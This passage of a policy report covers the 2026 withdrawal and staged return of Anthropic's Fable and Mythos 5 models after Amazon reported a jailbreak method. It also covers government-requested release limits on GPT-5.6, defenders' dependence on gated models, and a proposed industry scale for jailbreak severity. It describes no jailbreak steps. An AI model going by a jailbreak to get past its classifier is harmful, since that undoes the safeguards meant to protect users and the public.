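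Some signatories had interests of their own. Stamos works for an AI security company, and Katie Moussouris, another signatory, had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Moussouris warned that no fix could stop the behaviour without making the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic's eventual fix partly confirmed her warning.

### The staged return

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for a limited set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

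Fable was unavailable for about 19 days, an eighth of a five-month lead. American organisations in the first group lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer to get it back. Developers of open-weight models faced no such pause.

At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers when it began releasing the model on 26 June (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from" cyber defenders and others, but accepted it for the short term as the strongest path to a wider release. It also said it was using the time for further testing. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it.

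The White House denied having given permission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying that none "is required or granted" and that companies make their own release decisions. President Trump's executive order of 2 June barred mandatory licensing, but after the treatment of Anthropic, a company would have had good reason to see a request as more than a suggestion.

### Dependence on a few gatekeepers

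The episode showed that defenders who organise their repairs around a gated model depend on the developer to keep offering it and on the government to allow it. Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos 5 although nobody had accused most of them of anything.

The dependence is greater outside the United States. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable when it went offline. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can shut it off. Such concerns strengthened calls in Europe for AI systems under national control.

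Leaving these decisions entirely to the developers would not remove the dependence. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that affect national security, but criticises the White House for acting without a specific law or clear thresholds. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the export-control letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

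Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One proposed criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. Amazon's finding would have scored low on that criterion, so a shared scale might have spared defenders the shutdown. However, the scale would be voluntary and would not oblige a government to wait for a score before acting.
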